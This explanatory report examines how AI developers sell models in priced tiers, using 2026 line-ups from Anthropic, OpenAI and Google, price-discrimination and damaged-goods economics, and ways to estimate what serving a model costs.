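# Tiered Access to AI Models: Pricing, Safety and Fairness

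## How AI models are sold in tiers

Tiered access means offering an AI service in several versions, or tiers, that differ in price, ability, limits or conditions of access. A student's free chatbot, a programmer's $200-a-month subscription and a model open only to vetted security teams can all come from one company, and two of them may well run on the same underlying system. A regulator, evaluator or buyer who has to judge these tiers first needs an accurate list of how they differ. A price list is not enough, because several of the differences appear in help pages and footnotes instead.

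### Models, tokens and two ways to buy

The AI models discussed here are programs that take in text or images and produce text. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Running a model means doing arithmetic with its weights for every piece of text it reads or writes, so a model with fewer weights usually costs less to run. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without going through the developer. Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) can enforce tiers because they keep the weights of their leading models private and sell only the use of those models. Developers of open-weight models lack this control because anyone can download the weights.

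Sellers charge for use by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In English, 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 words. Sellers set one price per million tokens of input, the text a customer sends, and a higher price per million tokens of output, the text the model writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for that too. Google bills it as output, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

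Customers can pay a fixed monthly fee to use a model through an app, within usage limits, or pay by the token to send it requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API). The two are sold separately, so a subscriber to Claude's $20 Pro plan must pay extra to use the API, as Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan* explains.

### Three degrees of price discrimination

Tiered pricing can look like price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices for reasons other than differences in cost. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou divided price discrimination into three degrees, and the AI market has rough examples of all three.

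Under first-degree price discrimination, the seller charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. No seller knows enough to do this perfectly. The closest equivalent in AI is the individually negotiated contract. For example, Anthropic offers one form of its Enterprise plan through sales staff, who can find out what a customer needs before naming a price.

In second-degree price discrimination, the seller doesn't need to tell buyers apart in advance. The seller offers everyone the same menu, and buyers sort themselves by what they choose. Economists call the design of such menus screening. Claude's Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans are one example, and a discount for customers who can wait for their answers is another.

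In third-degree price discrimination, the seller groups buyers by an observable trait. Eligible nonprofits get a discount on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, and the price of Pro varies by region. The regional variation is a less clear example, because the displayed price includes tax in some regions.

Under this definition, price discrimination depends on costs as well as prices. A large model that sells at eighty times the price of a small one may cost that much more to run. Equal prices can also be discriminatory if one buyer is far more expensive to serve than another. Price lists don't include costs, so they aren't enough to establish whether a seller is discriminating.

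### What to write down

An inventory works best as a grid, with a row for each version and a column for each thing that can differ. Eight columns are worth including.

The first part of a tier is the model, identified by its exact version number. The second is reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Higher effort produces more output tokens and so costs more. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes five effort levels for the mid-priced GPT-6.1 Sol, from "low" to "max". Anthropic sets its most expensive public model to high effort by default and the next most expensive to medium. Two tiers tested at their default settings may therefore differ in effort as well as in model.

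Speed is a third difference between tiers. Anthropic's fast mode runs the same model up to two and a half times as fast for double the price, while customers who submit work in batches and wait pay half. OpenAI charges three times its standard rate for the "ultrafast" mode of GPT-6.2 Astra, and will charge six times from March 2027. Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, separates tiers less than it used to. In September, Anthropic's cheapest model accepted 200,000 tokens, a fifth of what the others accepted, but all four of its current public models accept a million.

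Tiers also differ in usage limits, which in the Claude apps apply over five hours and over a week, and in safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring intended to prevent harmful use or harmful behaviour. Safeguards do not follow price in any simple way. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 5.5 has broader biology safeguards than the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and that these also restrict research abilities with both good and bad uses. A biologist could therefore get more help from a cheaper model.

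Plans also differ in their data terms, which are easy to overlook. Anthropic may train its models on conversations from Claude's individual plans, paid or free, unless the user opts out. It does not train on conversations from Team and Enterprise plans by default. The eighth column covers advertising. A provider can fund a free plan with advertisements and charge for a plan without them.

### One company's line-up in December 2026

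The table applies the method to Anthropic. Model prices are in dollars per million tokens of input and output and come from *Claude Platform*, the company's page for developers.

| Version | Price | Open to | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50; five times that for prompts over 100,000 tokens | Any API customer | Small, fast model for high-volume work; medium effort by default |
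| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | Any API customer | Everyday coding and customer service; high effort by default |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | Any API customer | Long coding and office tasks; medium effort by default; broader biology safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Any API customer | Hardest technical work; high effort by default; strictest data retention |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Vetted organisations | Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards |
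| Free plan | $0 | Anyone | Sonnet and Haiku, within tight limits |
| Pro plan | $20 a month | Anyone | Adds Opus; Fable only for extra payment |
| Max plan | $100 a month | Anyone | Five times Pro's allowance, up to half of it on Fable |
| Ultra plan | $200 a month | Anyone | Ten times Pro's weekly allowance, up to half of it on Fable; no five-hour limit for verified accounts |

Under Fable's retention rule, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some business customers, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's public price list omits Mythos, so the price given here comes from Claude Fast's *Every Claude Model*, an independent guide.

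Pro costs $20 for one unit of weekly allowance, Max $100 for five and Ultra $200 for ten, so the price per unit is always $20 and heavy users get no bulk discount. Instead, their fee includes access to Fable, priority at busy times, and monthly API credits with a face value equal to the fee.

Anthropic's rivals sell their models in similar tiers. The OpenAI prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, except the price for GPT-6 Luna, which comes from an earlier OpenAI price list.

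| Company | Upper model | Middle model | Cheapest current model | Input price, upper to cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 | Claude Opus 5.5: $4 / $20 | Claude Haiku 5.5: $0.10 / $0.50 | 80 to 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Sol: $2 / $10 | GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 / $0.50 | 80 to 1 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon: $3 / $15 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen: $1.50 / $7.50 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: $0.25 / $1.50 | 12 to 1 |

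Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is more expensive than Neon. Carbon has cost $4 and $20 since 1 December, when a half-price promotion ended, so an inventory made in November would have ranked it below Neon on price.

Some specialist versions cost more than the general model, while others cost the same. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's security model for vetted users, costs $20 and $100, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's life-science model, also for vetted users, costs the same as GPT-6 Astra. Google charges the same for Neon and its cybersecurity version.

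Suppose a law firm sends a contract of 20,000 tokens and gets back a summary of 2,000. The job costs 24 cents on Fable 5.2 (0.02 × $8 + 0.002 × $40) and 0.3 cents on Haiku 5.5, one eightieth as much. If the contract is 150,000 tokens and the summary stays the same length, the job costs $1.28 on Fable and 8 cents on Haiku. The ratio falls from 80 to 16 because Haiku's higher rate for long prompts applies. This calculation assumes that both models write the same number of tokens, which they rarely do, so a buyer should compare the cost of a finished job. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra cost less per task than the company's earlier models despite a higher price per token, because it needed far fewer tokens in several evaluations.

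### When the name stays and the model changes

A list of subscription tiers can go out of date even when their names and prices stay the same. Claude's Pro plan cost $20 a month in May 2026 and still does, but the models it includes have changed. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and let Pro subscribers use it at no extra charge from 9 to 22 June, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a guide by the vendor Codersera. Under a permanent split that began on 20 July, Max includes Fable, while Pro subscribers pay for it with credits at API rates, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026). Someone who evaluated "Claude Pro" in mid-June and someone who did so in August could therefore have tested different models at the same price.

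The change can also benefit the buyer. The model rows of Anthropic's plan table were the same on 1 November and at the end of the month, listing "Fable" without a version number, although Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in between. Anthropic reports scores of 32.4% for the old model and 49.1% for the new one on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of programming ability. A safety test of "the Max plan" from October therefore describes a product that Max subscribers may no longer be using.

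Current names can also mislead. Until 30 October, Anthropic called its $200 plan "Max 20x". The "20x" referred to usage within a five-hour window, while the weekly allowance was ten times that of Pro, as the technology writer 梦瑶 (2026) explained in *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”* when the company renamed the plan Ultra. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) confirms that the fee and weekly allowance did not change. In ChatGPT, OpenAI has used "GPT-6" for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and "GPT-6 Pro" for GPT-6 Astra, so a user who thought "GPT-6" meant the flagship was using a model at one-fifth of the flagship's price.

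The model may change in the middle of a conversation. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, most Claude apps pass it to a different model, which is known as fallback. Flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, so an evaluator who sends biology questions to "Fable" in the app may be grading Opus. Published scores can mislead in a similar way, because the benchmark results on the Fable 5.2 page include cybersecurity and protein design figures for Mythos 5.2, which most readers cannot buy.

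A seller's own documents sometimes conflict. In its help article, Anthropic promises Pro subscribers priority at busy times, but in its plan table it says they don't get it. Each row of an inventory needs the exact model version, the effort setting, the date and the source document, and claims about a plan should be rechecked whenever the provider releases a model.

### Three reasons for a gap

With the differences on paper, the next question is why each one exists. There are three main possibilities, and they call for different responses.

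The lower-tier version may cost less to supply. A small model does less arithmetic per token, and a batch job can wait for idle machines. Many small models get part of their ability from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. A low price therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the developer made the model worse on purpose. Differences of this kind are ordinary in commerce, as between small and large cars.

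The seller may instead limit the lower version to protect sales of the higher one. It could supply the better version at no extra cost but fears that buyers would stop paying for the expensive tier. Economists call the result a damaged good. This case interests competition and consumer regulators most and is the hardest to prove from outside the company.

The last reason is the danger of misuse. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is capable enough in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to help someone carry out wide-reaching attacks, and it blocks or limits those abilities for the public. Verified security teams and life scientists can apply for looser settings. Mythos 5.2, which requires vetting, costs the same as Fable 5.2, and customers who fail the vetting cannot buy it at any publicly listed price. These terms are hard to reconcile with an attempt to push buyers to a more expensive tier.

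Most gaps between tiers are harder to explain. Fable, for example, is not included in the Free or Pro allowances. Danger does not explain its exclusion from Pro, since any Pro subscriber can buy Fable with credits and without vetting. Cost might explain it, because at API rates a $20 fee would cover only 83 of the short contract summaries above on Fable, compared with more than 6,600 on Haiku. But API rates include a profit margin that Anthropic does not publish, so they do not show what Fable costs to run. Including Fable in Pro could lose the company money on every heavy user if the margin is small, but if it is large, the exclusion may serve mainly to sell Max.

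## Why a seller offers several versions at different prices

A seller may restrict a cheap version to protect sales of an expensive one. Economists have found that whether the seller gains from this depends mostly on how much each group of buyers minds the restriction.

In *Influence des péages* (1849), the French engineer Jules Dupuit described a bookseller who could afford to sell a book at 6 francs but starts at 100. When sales at that price stop, he brings out a second edition at 50 francs and then sells the leftover copies at 30. He follows with an illustrated edition at 20 francs, one in instalments at 15, a popular edition at 10 and a compact one at 6. Dupuit also gave figures for a seller who must choose a single price for a product that costs one franc to make. At 100 francs, 100 people buy and the seller earns a profit of 9,900 francs. At 20 francs, 1,000 people buy and the profit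 rises to 19,000, but at 10 francs, 1,500 people buy and it falls to 13,500. With any single price, the seller gives up either the high payments of a few buyers or sales to many others, and a series of editions lets him collect both.

Dupuit is better known for arguing that railway companies left the roofs off third-class carriages so that passengers who could afford second class would not travel third class. A roof would have cost the companies little.

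*Privacy, Economics, and Price Discrimination on the Internet* (Odlyzko, 2003) points out that railways had a strong reason to vary price and quality because they had high fixed costs and low costs per extra passenger. In Odlyzko's example, a consultant will write a report only for $1,500 or more. One client would pay up to $700 for it and another up to $1,000. No single price would raise $1,500, but charging them $650 and $950 would raise $1,600. An AI developer is in a similar position because it pays for training before it sells anything.

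In 1998 the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian popularised the name "versioning" for this practice. They wrote about information goods such as software, which cost a lot to create and almost nothing to copy, and advised sellers to design the best version first and remove features to make the others.

### Two groups of buyers and two models

Suppose an AI company has 100 potential customers a month, of whom 20 are professionals and 80 are casual users. It knows these numbers but cannot tell which customers are which. It can offer a full model, a light model or both.

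| Per customer, per month | Full model | Light model |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a professional | $100 | $40 |
| Value to a casual user | $30 | $20 |
| Cost to serve | $10 | $2 |

If the company sells only one version, it earns the most by selling the full model at $30. All 100 customers buy it, each brings in $20 after costs, and the profit is $2,000. At $100, only the professionals buy the full model, and the profit is $1,800. Selling only the light model also earns at most $1,800, at a price of $20.

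To sell both versions, the company must set prices that meet two constraints. The participation constraint is that each buyer must find their version worth at least its price. The self-selection constraint is that each buyer must prefer the version meant for them to the other one.

Casual users value the light model at $20, so the company can charge no more than that for it. Professionals would pay up to $100 for the full model if it were the only one available. But they can buy the light model for $20 and get $40 of value from it, a gain of $20. The full model has to give them at least the same gain, so its price cannot exceed $100 − $20 = $80. At $81, they would gain only $19 from the full model, so all 20 professionals would buy the light one and the company's profit would fall to $1,800. At exactly $80, they gain equally from either model, and a discount of one cent would lead them to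 choose the full one.

Casual users have no reason to buy the full model, because it costs $80 and is worth $30 to them. The company earns 80 × ($20 − $2) = $1,440 from casual users and 20 × ($80 − $10) = $1,400 from professionals. The total of $2,840 is 42% more than the best single offer would earn. The increase comes largely from professionals, who now pay $80 instead of $30.

Some of that profit comes from the light model's lower running cost. Suppose the light model costs $10 to serve, the same as the full model. Selling both versions then earns 80 × $10 + 20 × $70 = $2,200, which is still more than $2,000. The light model is now a damaged good. The company would keep offering it as long as serving it cost less than $12.50, which is more than the full model costs to serve.

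The result also depends on the mix of customers. With the original costs, selling two versions is most profitable if between 4 and 47 of the 100 customers are professionals. If both models cost $10, the range narrows to between 17 and 33. With fewer professionals, the company earns more by selling everyone the full model at $30, and with more of them, by selling only to professionals at $100.

### Why the lower version gets worse and the top one does not

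The company would like to charge professionals $100, but it can charge only $80 because at a higher price they would switch to the light model. It can raise that limit by making the light model less useful to them.

Suppose the light model includes a programming tool worth $1 a month to a casual user and $11 to a professional. Without the tool, the light model sells for $19 and is worth $29 to a professional. A professional would then gain $10 by choosing it, so the full model's price can rise to $90. The company loses $80 from casual users and gains $200 from professionals, so its profit rises to $2,960, even if removing the tool saves nothing. In general, with this mix of customers, removing a feature raises profit if professionals value it more than five times as much as casual users do.

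Removing a feature from the full model would have no such benefit. Professionals would pay less for the model, and the seller has no need to deter casual users, who would not pay $80 for it anyway.

Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, proved that this pattern is general under their assumptions. In their model a buyer with taste θ values a product of quality q at θ × q, and each further step in quality costs more to supply than the one before. An efficient seller would raise each buyer's quality until the last step cost exactly what it was worth to that buyer. For two groups, with n₁ buyers of low taste θ₁ and n₂ buyers of high taste θ₂, the monopolist stops raising the lower quality when

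marginal cost of quality = θ₁ − (n₂ / n₁) × (θ₂ − θ₁).

The efficient rule would have only θ₁ on the right-hand side. The subtracted term is the revenue the seller loses on high-taste buyers when it improves the lower version. If that term is large enough, the seller does not serve low-taste buyers. Nothing is subtracted for the upper version, so high-taste buyers get the efficient quality at a higher price.

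In this model, the seller can always increase profit by reducing the quality of the lower version somewhat. At the efficient quality, the last improvement costs about as much to produce as low-taste buyers will pay for it, so the seller loses almost nothing by leaving it out. But the price the seller can charge high-taste buyers rises in direct proportion to the cut in quality.

The same happens when tastes vary continuously. Suppose buyers' taste for quality, θ, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and quality q costs q²/2 to produce. A competitive market gives each buyer a quality of θ, while a monopolist gives 2θ − 1. The keenest buyer gets a quality of 1 in both cases. Under monopoly, a buyer with a taste of 0.8 gets 0.6 instead of 0.8, one with a taste of 0.6 gets 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the lower half of the market gets nothing. Mussa and Rosen also found that the monopolist extends the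 range of qualities downward, so a competitive market might not offer a very poor cheap tier.

The result that the top version is undistorted assumes that the seller pays for quality on every unit, as a carmaker does. *Screening in Digital Monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2024) assumes instead that the seller pays once to develop its best version and can then copy or degrade it for free. Under that assumption, the best version is also worse than it should be, because the seller recovers its investment only through the extra price that buyers of the top version will pay, which is less than the improvement would be worth if everyone received it. The paper also finds that a seller who cannot offer degraded versions sells its best version to more buyers, but develops a worse one.

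AI companies pay a large one-time cost for training, as in Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, and a computing cost for every answer, as in Mussa and Rosen's. Neither model's result fully applies to them, and even the flagship may be distorted.

### Damaged goods

In *Damaged Goods* (1996), Deneckere and McAfee observed that many manufacturers deliberately make part of their output worse, and argued that this can sometimes leave everyone better off. Their best-known case is a laser printer. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), IBM introduced a cheaper model in 1990 that was 50% slower, and an American computer magazine discovered that the two printers were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down. Those chips presumably made the slower printer slightly more expensive to produce.

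*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) adds the example of a DVD player from Sharp. The cheaper model could play European discs, but the plastic cover of its remote control hid the button needed to do so, and owners cut a hole in the cover to reach it. McAfee also tested a rumour that FedEx deliberately delayed its second-day parcels. On 22 March 2006, he sent a next-day and a second-day package from Pasadena to each of four destinations. FedEx's tracking records showed that three of the second-day packages waited in Los Angeles for a day and then travelled as fast as next-day ones. He called the results mixed. Four pairs of packages on one day are a small sample, and a carrier might also hold parcels back because its aircraft are full.

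Damaging a product is most profitable when it lowers the value as much as possible for buyers who would pay for the better version and as little as possible for everyone else. The old airline rule that a discount ticket must include a Saturday night away came close to this ideal. It hardly mattered to holidaymakers, but business travellers wanted to be home for the weekend. In the example, the ideal light model would still be worth $20 to casual users but only $20 to professionals. The company could then charge $100 for the full model and earn $3,240, as much as if it could refuse to sell the light model to professionals.

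A weekly usage limit on an AI plan has a similar effect if casual users never reach it and professionals reach it early in the week. Slow responses at busy times and a surcharge on very long documents may also affect mainly heavy users. All of these restrictions can also reduce computing costs, so their use doesn't prove that the seller is damaging its product.

### When a single version earns more

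McAfee derived an exact test for whether a seller should add a damaged version when both versions cost the same to supply. The test uses the ratio of each buyer's value for the damaged version, minus the serving cost, to that buyer's value for the full version, minus the same cost. If this ratio rises or stays level as buyers' values rise, the seller should offer only the full version. If the ratio is falling at the price the seller would charge for the full version alone, adding the damaged version increases profit.

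With both models costing $10, the ratio is ($20 − $10) / ($30 − $10) = 0.50 for a casual user and ($40 − $10) / ($100 − $10) = 0.33 for a professional. The ratio is lower for the professional, so versioning can be more profitable. Now suppose that everyone values the light model at two-thirds as much as the full one, so casual users still value it at $20 but professionals value it at $67. The company can then charge only $53 for the full model, and the two versions earn $1,667, less than the $2,000 from selling the full model alone. When the models cost the same, two versions earn more only if professionals value the light model at less than $50.

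A seller therefore never gains from damage that reduces a product's value by the same percentage or the same dollar amount for every buyer, unless the damage also saves money. An AI company would gain nothing by making its cheap model 20% less useful to everyone at the same serving cost, but it might gain a good deal by removing a feature that only professionals need. Someone who suspects that a tier is a damaged good should compare how much different users lose from the restriction, since a general impression that the cheap model is worse is not much help.

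Eric Anderson and James Dana independently reached a more general form of the same condition. As McAfee describes it, selling several versions raises profit when the percentage gain from the better version is larger for buyers who value the product more, but not when it is smaller. Hemant Bhargava and Vidyanand Choudhary later gave a rule for information goods that a seller can apply with market research. The seller should add the lower version if it would win a larger share of the market than the higher one when each is offered alone at its best price. Their rule suits a market with a smooth spread of buyers. In the equal-cost example, either model offered alone would sell to all 100 customers, so the rule does not settle whether to add the lower version, although selling both earns more.

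When versions differ in cost, the seller's choice of which to offer also depends on how cost rises with quality. Stephen Salant showed in 1989 that Mussa and Rosen's menu of qualities depends on the cost of quality rising steeply enough. *Nonconvex Production Technology and Price Discrimination* (Jing and Radner, 2004) found that a monopolist skips the qualities where unit cost rises in a straight line or is higher than a smoothly steepening curve would allow. A seller might therefore not offer a medium-sized AI model that costs nearly as much to run as its flagship.

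Real product lines do not always fit the theory. McAfee found that it explained the Home and Professional versions of Windows XP well but was "not very helpful" for Microsoft Office 2003. The standard edition of Office lacked a brochure-making program that home users might want and included PowerPoint, which they probably did not need.

### Many tasks and one index of demand

AI customers differ in many more ways than the buyers in these economic models, who differ in only one. One customer may use AI for contracts and another for homework, and each makes both trivial and important requests. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, a seller can still describe each customer by one number.

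In their model, a user has a large set of tasks and attaches a value w to accuracy on each. Accuracy depends on the number of input tokens x, the number of output tokens y and the number of tokens z used for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the customer's own data. The leading formula is

accuracy = x^α × y^β × (b + z)^γ,

where b is the quality of the model before fine-tuning. The exponents α, β and γ add up to less than one, so each additional token helps less than the one before.

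A user with a fixed number of tokens will spend more of them on valuable tasks, up to the point where one more token would add equal value anywhere. Once users have done this, the value they get from a package of X input, Y output and Z fine-tuning tokens comes to θ × X^α × Y^β × (b + Z)^γ. The separate tasks now appear only in the index θ:

θ = (average of w^(1/(1−α−β)) over all tasks)^(1−α−β).

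If α and β are both one quarter, the index θ is the square root of the average squared task value. A lawyer who can use the model for a quarter of the possible tasks, and values each of those at 0.8, has an index of √(0.25 × 0.64) = 0.4. A student who values every task at 0.4 has the same index. They use the model for different things, but they will choose the same plan and pay the same amount, so the seller doesn't need to tell them apart.

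With θ as the taste for quality, the seller's problem is the one Mussa and Rosen solved. The seller can implement the solution with a menu of two-part tariffs, each combining an upfront fee with a price per token. Customers sort themselves, because heavy users will accept a high fee to get a low price per token, while light users prefer the opposite. Each tariff sets the price per token at θ / φ(θ) times its cost, where φ(θ) is the customer's index minus an allowance for the discounts the seller must leave to customers with higher indices. As in Mussa and Rosen's model, the allowance is zero for the customer with the highest index.

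The table applies the formulas to three customers from Bergemann and colleagues' numerical example, in which the number of tasks and the value per task are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Customers with an index below one third get no offer they would accept.

| Demand index θ | Upfront fee | Price per token, as a multiple of cost | Total payment, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
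| 0.6 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The heaviest user buys tokens at cost, and all the profit on that user comes from the fee. The phrase "higher markups for more intensive users" in the paper's abstract is therefore true of the profit per customer but not of the price per token. In the same example, the seller loses about a tenth of its potential profit because it cannot control which tasks customers use their tokens for.

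The single index works only if tokens are equally productive in every task. If some tasks need long documents and others need long reasoning, two customers with the same index may want different mixtures of tokens, so one number is not enough to describe them. The 2025 model also includes only one base AI model, so it cannot explain why a company would sell Haiku alongside Fable.

### Several models and an open-source rival

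*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, October 2025, revised March 2026) deals with the second problem in a later version of the theory. In this version, customers buy a budget and spend it on different types of token. The seller prices each type at marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more token, and makes its profit on the sale of the budget. The revision extends the analysis to a seller with several models and to a proprietary leader that competes with open-source models.

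*How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, where Smolin works, describes the plans that can result. In a maximum-spend plan, customers buy credits and use them until they run out. In a minimum-spend plan, they commit to spending at least a certain amount each month in return for lower prices per token. A seller with several models can let customers spend one budget on any of them, with stronger models using it up faster. It can also reserve the strongest models for the higher plans.

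In March 2026, TSE gave Anthropic as an example of the first approach, because its paid plans all included the same family of models and differed in the amount of use. Since July, Anthropic has also kept Fable out of Pro's allowance, so it now uses both approaches. The theory also implies that heavy users often pay less per token, which fits Claude less well because its larger plans offer extras instead of a bulk discount.

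Developers who buy through the API usually pay a constant price per token, with no subscription fee and no published volume discount. TSE takes this as a sign that providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, because constant prices equal to marginal cost would maximise the total value of the service. It also cites a fall of about 90% in the price of GPT-4-level ability over 16 months. But a constant price can include a large margin, and falling costs or competition could have produced the same decline, so neither observation shows that providers are putting growth first.

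In TSE's account, when an open-source rival enters, low-value users switch to it and high-value users stay with the premium models. The proprietary seller then cuts prices for users in the middle, who might otherwise leave or split their spending.

The two-group example shows how strong the pressure can be, although it has no middle. Suppose anyone can get an open-weight model as good as the light model for $2, the cost of running it. A professional gains $38 by using it, so the most the company can charge for the full model is $62, a limit that now depends on a rival's model instead of the company's own light model. The company earns nothing on the light model, and its profit falls from $2,840 to $1,040.

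### Where the monopoly assumption fails

Most of these results assume a single seller, but the AI market has several. Anthropic's and OpenAI's token prices are identical for their leading general models and for their cheapest ones. This suggests that each company watches the other's prices, but it does not show whether the two compete hard or merely follow each other.

Competition appears to be weaker for demanding work. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It found that proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic had both high prices and high usage, while open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen served large volumes at low prices. Usage responded only weakly to price, which the study attributes to proprietary sellers' pricing power in important applications. The comparison cannot fully establish this,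 because the expensive models are also better, and the study dates from January, before most of the models now on sale were released. If this interpretation is right, the monopoly theory describes flagships better than small models, whose prices are kept close to cost by open-weight rivals.

Large customers can also buy from several companies at once, which weakens each seller's control over the versions and prices it offers. Sellers may still keep some pricing power because buyers cannot easily tell which offer is cheaper. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) describes ChatGPT Enterprise as charging a flat rate per user, while Claude Enterprise combines a fee per user with metered tokens. Output tokens cost between two and six times as much as input tokens, depending on the model, so moving a job to another model changes the structure of the bill as well as its size.

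Resale is another limit. If professionals could buy light subscriptions cheaply and combine them into something as good as the full model, the seller could no longer charge $80. Mussa and Rosen's model excludes such combinations because each buyer purchases only one unit. Odlyzko notes that airlines prevent resale by selling tickets to named passengers. An AI company can try to prevent it with account checks and usage limits, though not for open-weight models.

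Sellers can still offer several versions at different prices when they face competition. Odlyzko argues that price discrimination has often increased along with competition while reducing sellers' profits, as happened on the railways in the nineteenth century. Dall'Ara and Sartori reach a more extreme result in a model where companies first choose how good a product to develop and then set prices. Any quality that a second company can also supply ends up free, so only the company with the best product earns anything, and only from the part of its quality that no rival can match. AI prices don't fall that far because running a model costs money. But their result suggests that when a company claims competition keeps its prices down, a regulator should check whether a rival offers a close substitute for the flagship. Cheap alternatives to the small model only loosely limit what the flagship's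 most dependent users pay.

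## Telling a cheaper product from a deliberately restricted one

Outsiders rarely have a seller's accounts, so they cannot see directly whether an eighty-fold price gap between two AI models reflects costs, scarce chips or market power. They can still learn a good deal from what rivals charge for similar models, how much a restriction saves the seller, and how prices change when a competitor arrives.

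### What an answer costs to produce

Every answer from an AI model uses expensive chips, unlike an extra copy of a computer program, so a restriction can save the seller money. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure does not show how much went to serving customers.

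The cost of an answer depends partly on the model's size. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The arithmetic per token grows with the number of active parameters, as *From Hype to ROI* (2026) explains, but the chips must hold all the parameters in memory, which for V4 Pro would take 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

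Length also affects cost. A model can process the tokens of a prompt together but has to write its answer one token at a time. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) attributes the price of output tokens, five or six times that of input tokens, to this difference rather than to a choice of margin. A model with a low price per token can still cost more overall if it uses more tokens. In an example from *MALBO* (2025), Qwen-3 cost $934, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

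Batching, in which a chip works on several customers' requests at once, lowers the cost but makes each customer wait longer. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, estimate the time a batch takes as

time = a·x² + b·x + c + y × (d + e·B + f·B·x),

where x is the number of input tokens, y the number of output tokens and B the number of requests in the batch. The other letters are constants for the hardware. The seller's cost per request is proportional to this time divided by B. Suppose each output token takes 20 milliseconds plus half a millisecond for every request in the batch. A request on its own uses 20.5 milliseconds of chip time per token. In a batch of 64, the customer waits 52 milliseconds per token, but each request uses only 0.8 milliseconds of the chip's time. The wait is two and a half times as long and the cost is 96% lower.

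Large batches need many customers. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) calculates that an Nvidia H100 chip serving the open model Mixtral 8x7B at one request a second leaves most of its capacity unused, which raises the cost to $15.25 per million tokens, more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cost also depends on the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives estimates from $1.41 to $5.92 for V4 Pro on different hardware at one service setting. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) concludes that a token has no single fixed cost. An outsider who tries to calculate a closed model's cost from first principles will therefore get a wide range at best.

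### What rival hosts charge for an open model

Competition between hosts of open-weight models can provide a better estimate. Anyone may run such a model and sell its use, so a host that charges far more than its costs risks losing customers to another host of the same model. The resulting market price is a rough upper limit on the cost of serving a model of that ability. It excludes the cost of training, which the host did not pay for.

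The table lists prices for V4 Pro on 16 November 2026, taken from DeepInfra's *Best DeepSeek V4 Pro API Providers (2026)*. DeepInfra is one of the hosts and ranks itself first, but the speeds come from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The last column shows the cost of processing the law firm's contract, with 20,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output.

| Host | Input / output price per million tokens | Output tokens per second | Contract summary |
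|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, peak hours | $1.32 / $3.96 | 94 | 3.4 cents |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.66 / $1.98 | not given | 1.7 cents |
| DigitalOcean | $1.32 / $3.96 | 140 | 3.4 cents |
| SiliconFlow | $1.32 / $3.96 | 41 | 3.4 cents |
| DeepInfra | $1.30 / $2.60 | 65 | 3.1 cents |

Six of the seven hosts in the full comparison charge exactly the same price, although their speeds differ more than threefold. They probably copied DeepSeek's list price instead of basing prices on their own costs, so DeepInfra's lower price is a better guide to what the model costs to run.

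Suppose the law firm finds V4 Pro's summaries as good as those of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs 6 cents for the job. About half of Sonnet's price would then reflect something other than the cost of serving a model that capable, perhaps Anthropic's margin, the recovery of training costs or a less efficient model.

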